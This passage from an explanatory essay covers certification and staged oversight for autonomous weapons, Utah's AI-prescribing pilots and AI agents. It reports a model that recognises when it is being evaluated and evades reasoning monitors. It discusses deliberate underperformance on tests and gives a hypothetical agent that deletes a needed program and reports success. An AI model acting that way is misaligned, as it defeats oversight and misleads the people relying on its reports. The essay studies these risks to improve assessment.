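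Cummings gave two examples of mistakes people made while fully in control. In 1994, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had confused its location with that of a warehouse about 500 yards away.

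Under Cummings's proposal, a senior decision-maker would certify that a target was legitimate and specify under what conditions. Separately, tests would have to show that the weapon was better than people at identifying such targets and responding to unexpected events, and that it was secure against hacking. Cummings thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought no weapon that relied on machine learning could meet it for moving targets. She also wanted to end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

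Certifying the weapon would not have prevented the embassy strike, because a missile that worked perfectly would still have hit the wrong building. Cummings accepts that planners can make such mistakes, but says it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

Testing the weapon is harder than the proposal suggests. Cummings herself wrote that engineers could not predict when a computer vision system would misidentify something. Even if they knew what to test, they would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 times. The trials would also have to resemble the battles in which an army would use the weapon. Ukrainian developers keep revising their drones' software as Russian decoys and jamming change, so a drone certified in spring might need to be tested again by autumn.

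A weapon that performs well on average can also have a serious weakness. It might be better than soldiers at recognising tanks but much worse at recognising surrender, so it should have to meet the standard separately for each kind of situation. The Red Cross's moral objection to such weapons would remain whatever the test results.

Certificates for AI agents would face the same problem of constant revision. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. The certificate would apply only to a particular model with particular instructions and tools, in a particular setting. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate, though a small change might need only a quick review.

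### Loosening oversight in stages

A regulator can supervise a system closely at first and relax that supervision as evidence comes in, instead of deciding everything before release. In October 2026, for example, Utah let an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review).

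According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week. The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not treat severe acne.

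The doctor's control changes much more between the stages than the doctor's skill. In the first stage the doctor can stop a bad prescription, but later can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has started using it. This risk is reasonable with a mild skin treatment but would be much larger with a drug that can kill.

Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, doctors would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, which is enough to reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. A problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring among the first 100 patients, and a 45% chance among the first 600. The doctors may also develop automation bias, trusting the system's recommendations too readily. The company could check for this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions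 to those the doctors review, and removing them before they reach patients.

Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The acne pilot has fewer than half as many patients in its first two stages, even though its AI chooses the original treatment. The smaller number may be justified because the treatments are less dangerous.

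Some people think the safeguards are inadequate. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the system must pass cases with conflicting information to a doctor, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that some experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. A system that can only choose from a short list needs a narrower exam than a doctor, but the exam should test whether it recognises patients who need something that isn't on the list.

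The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla Health* (2026) also covers accountability. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and it needs the state's signed approval to change the safety protocol. Both rules would be useful for the dental practice's agent. Even with these rules, Utah cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello explains that the courts have not yet decided whether Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

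### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when OpenAI was evaluating it, and that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Recognising a test does not prove that a model changed its behaviour as a result, but the error could be large if it did. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Assessors would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. They would also underestimate the capability of a model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills.

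Assessors can make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating real tasks from the company's own use of Codex. Assessors can also keep checking after release, as Utah's doctors do. Limits on what an agent can reach help even if it recognises a test and behaves well only then, because an agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them after release unless it finds a way around the limit.

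### What if the agent chooses its own steps?

A more basic objection is that this procedure treats an AI agent as a complicated gun or bomb. An assessor can list the steps of a shot or a missile launch in advance, but an agent may reach the same goal through different steps each time.

Sienicki and Sienicki doubt that AI is fundamentally unlike all earlier technology, since even a thermostat responds to its surroundings and older software could make plans. They think the important differences are how many kinds of task one model can do and how easily people can connect it to tools. Those differences can still leave a list of steps incomplete. Suppose the dental practice's agent finds an old program that it cannot update, and removes it. The X-ray machine needed that program, but the agent reports success because everything left is up to date. Nobody had listed removing programs as a step,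 so nobody had considered who should approve it.

The assessor therefore also needs a list of what the agent can read, change, delete, send and spend. For each permission, as for each step, someone should be able to stop the agent and someone should be responsible for the result. The practice could then forbid the agent to remove programs, or require the technician's approval first.

The comparison between novices, experts and the system alone still works, as long as assessors count harmful side effects as failures, such as an update disabling the X-ray machine. Assessors still need to ask who could copy or modify the system, but the rule about repeating the assessment has to cover any new tool, permission or model, even if the system takes over no new step. Tests of single steps lose the most usefulness, because an agent that finds another route may never use the steps tested.
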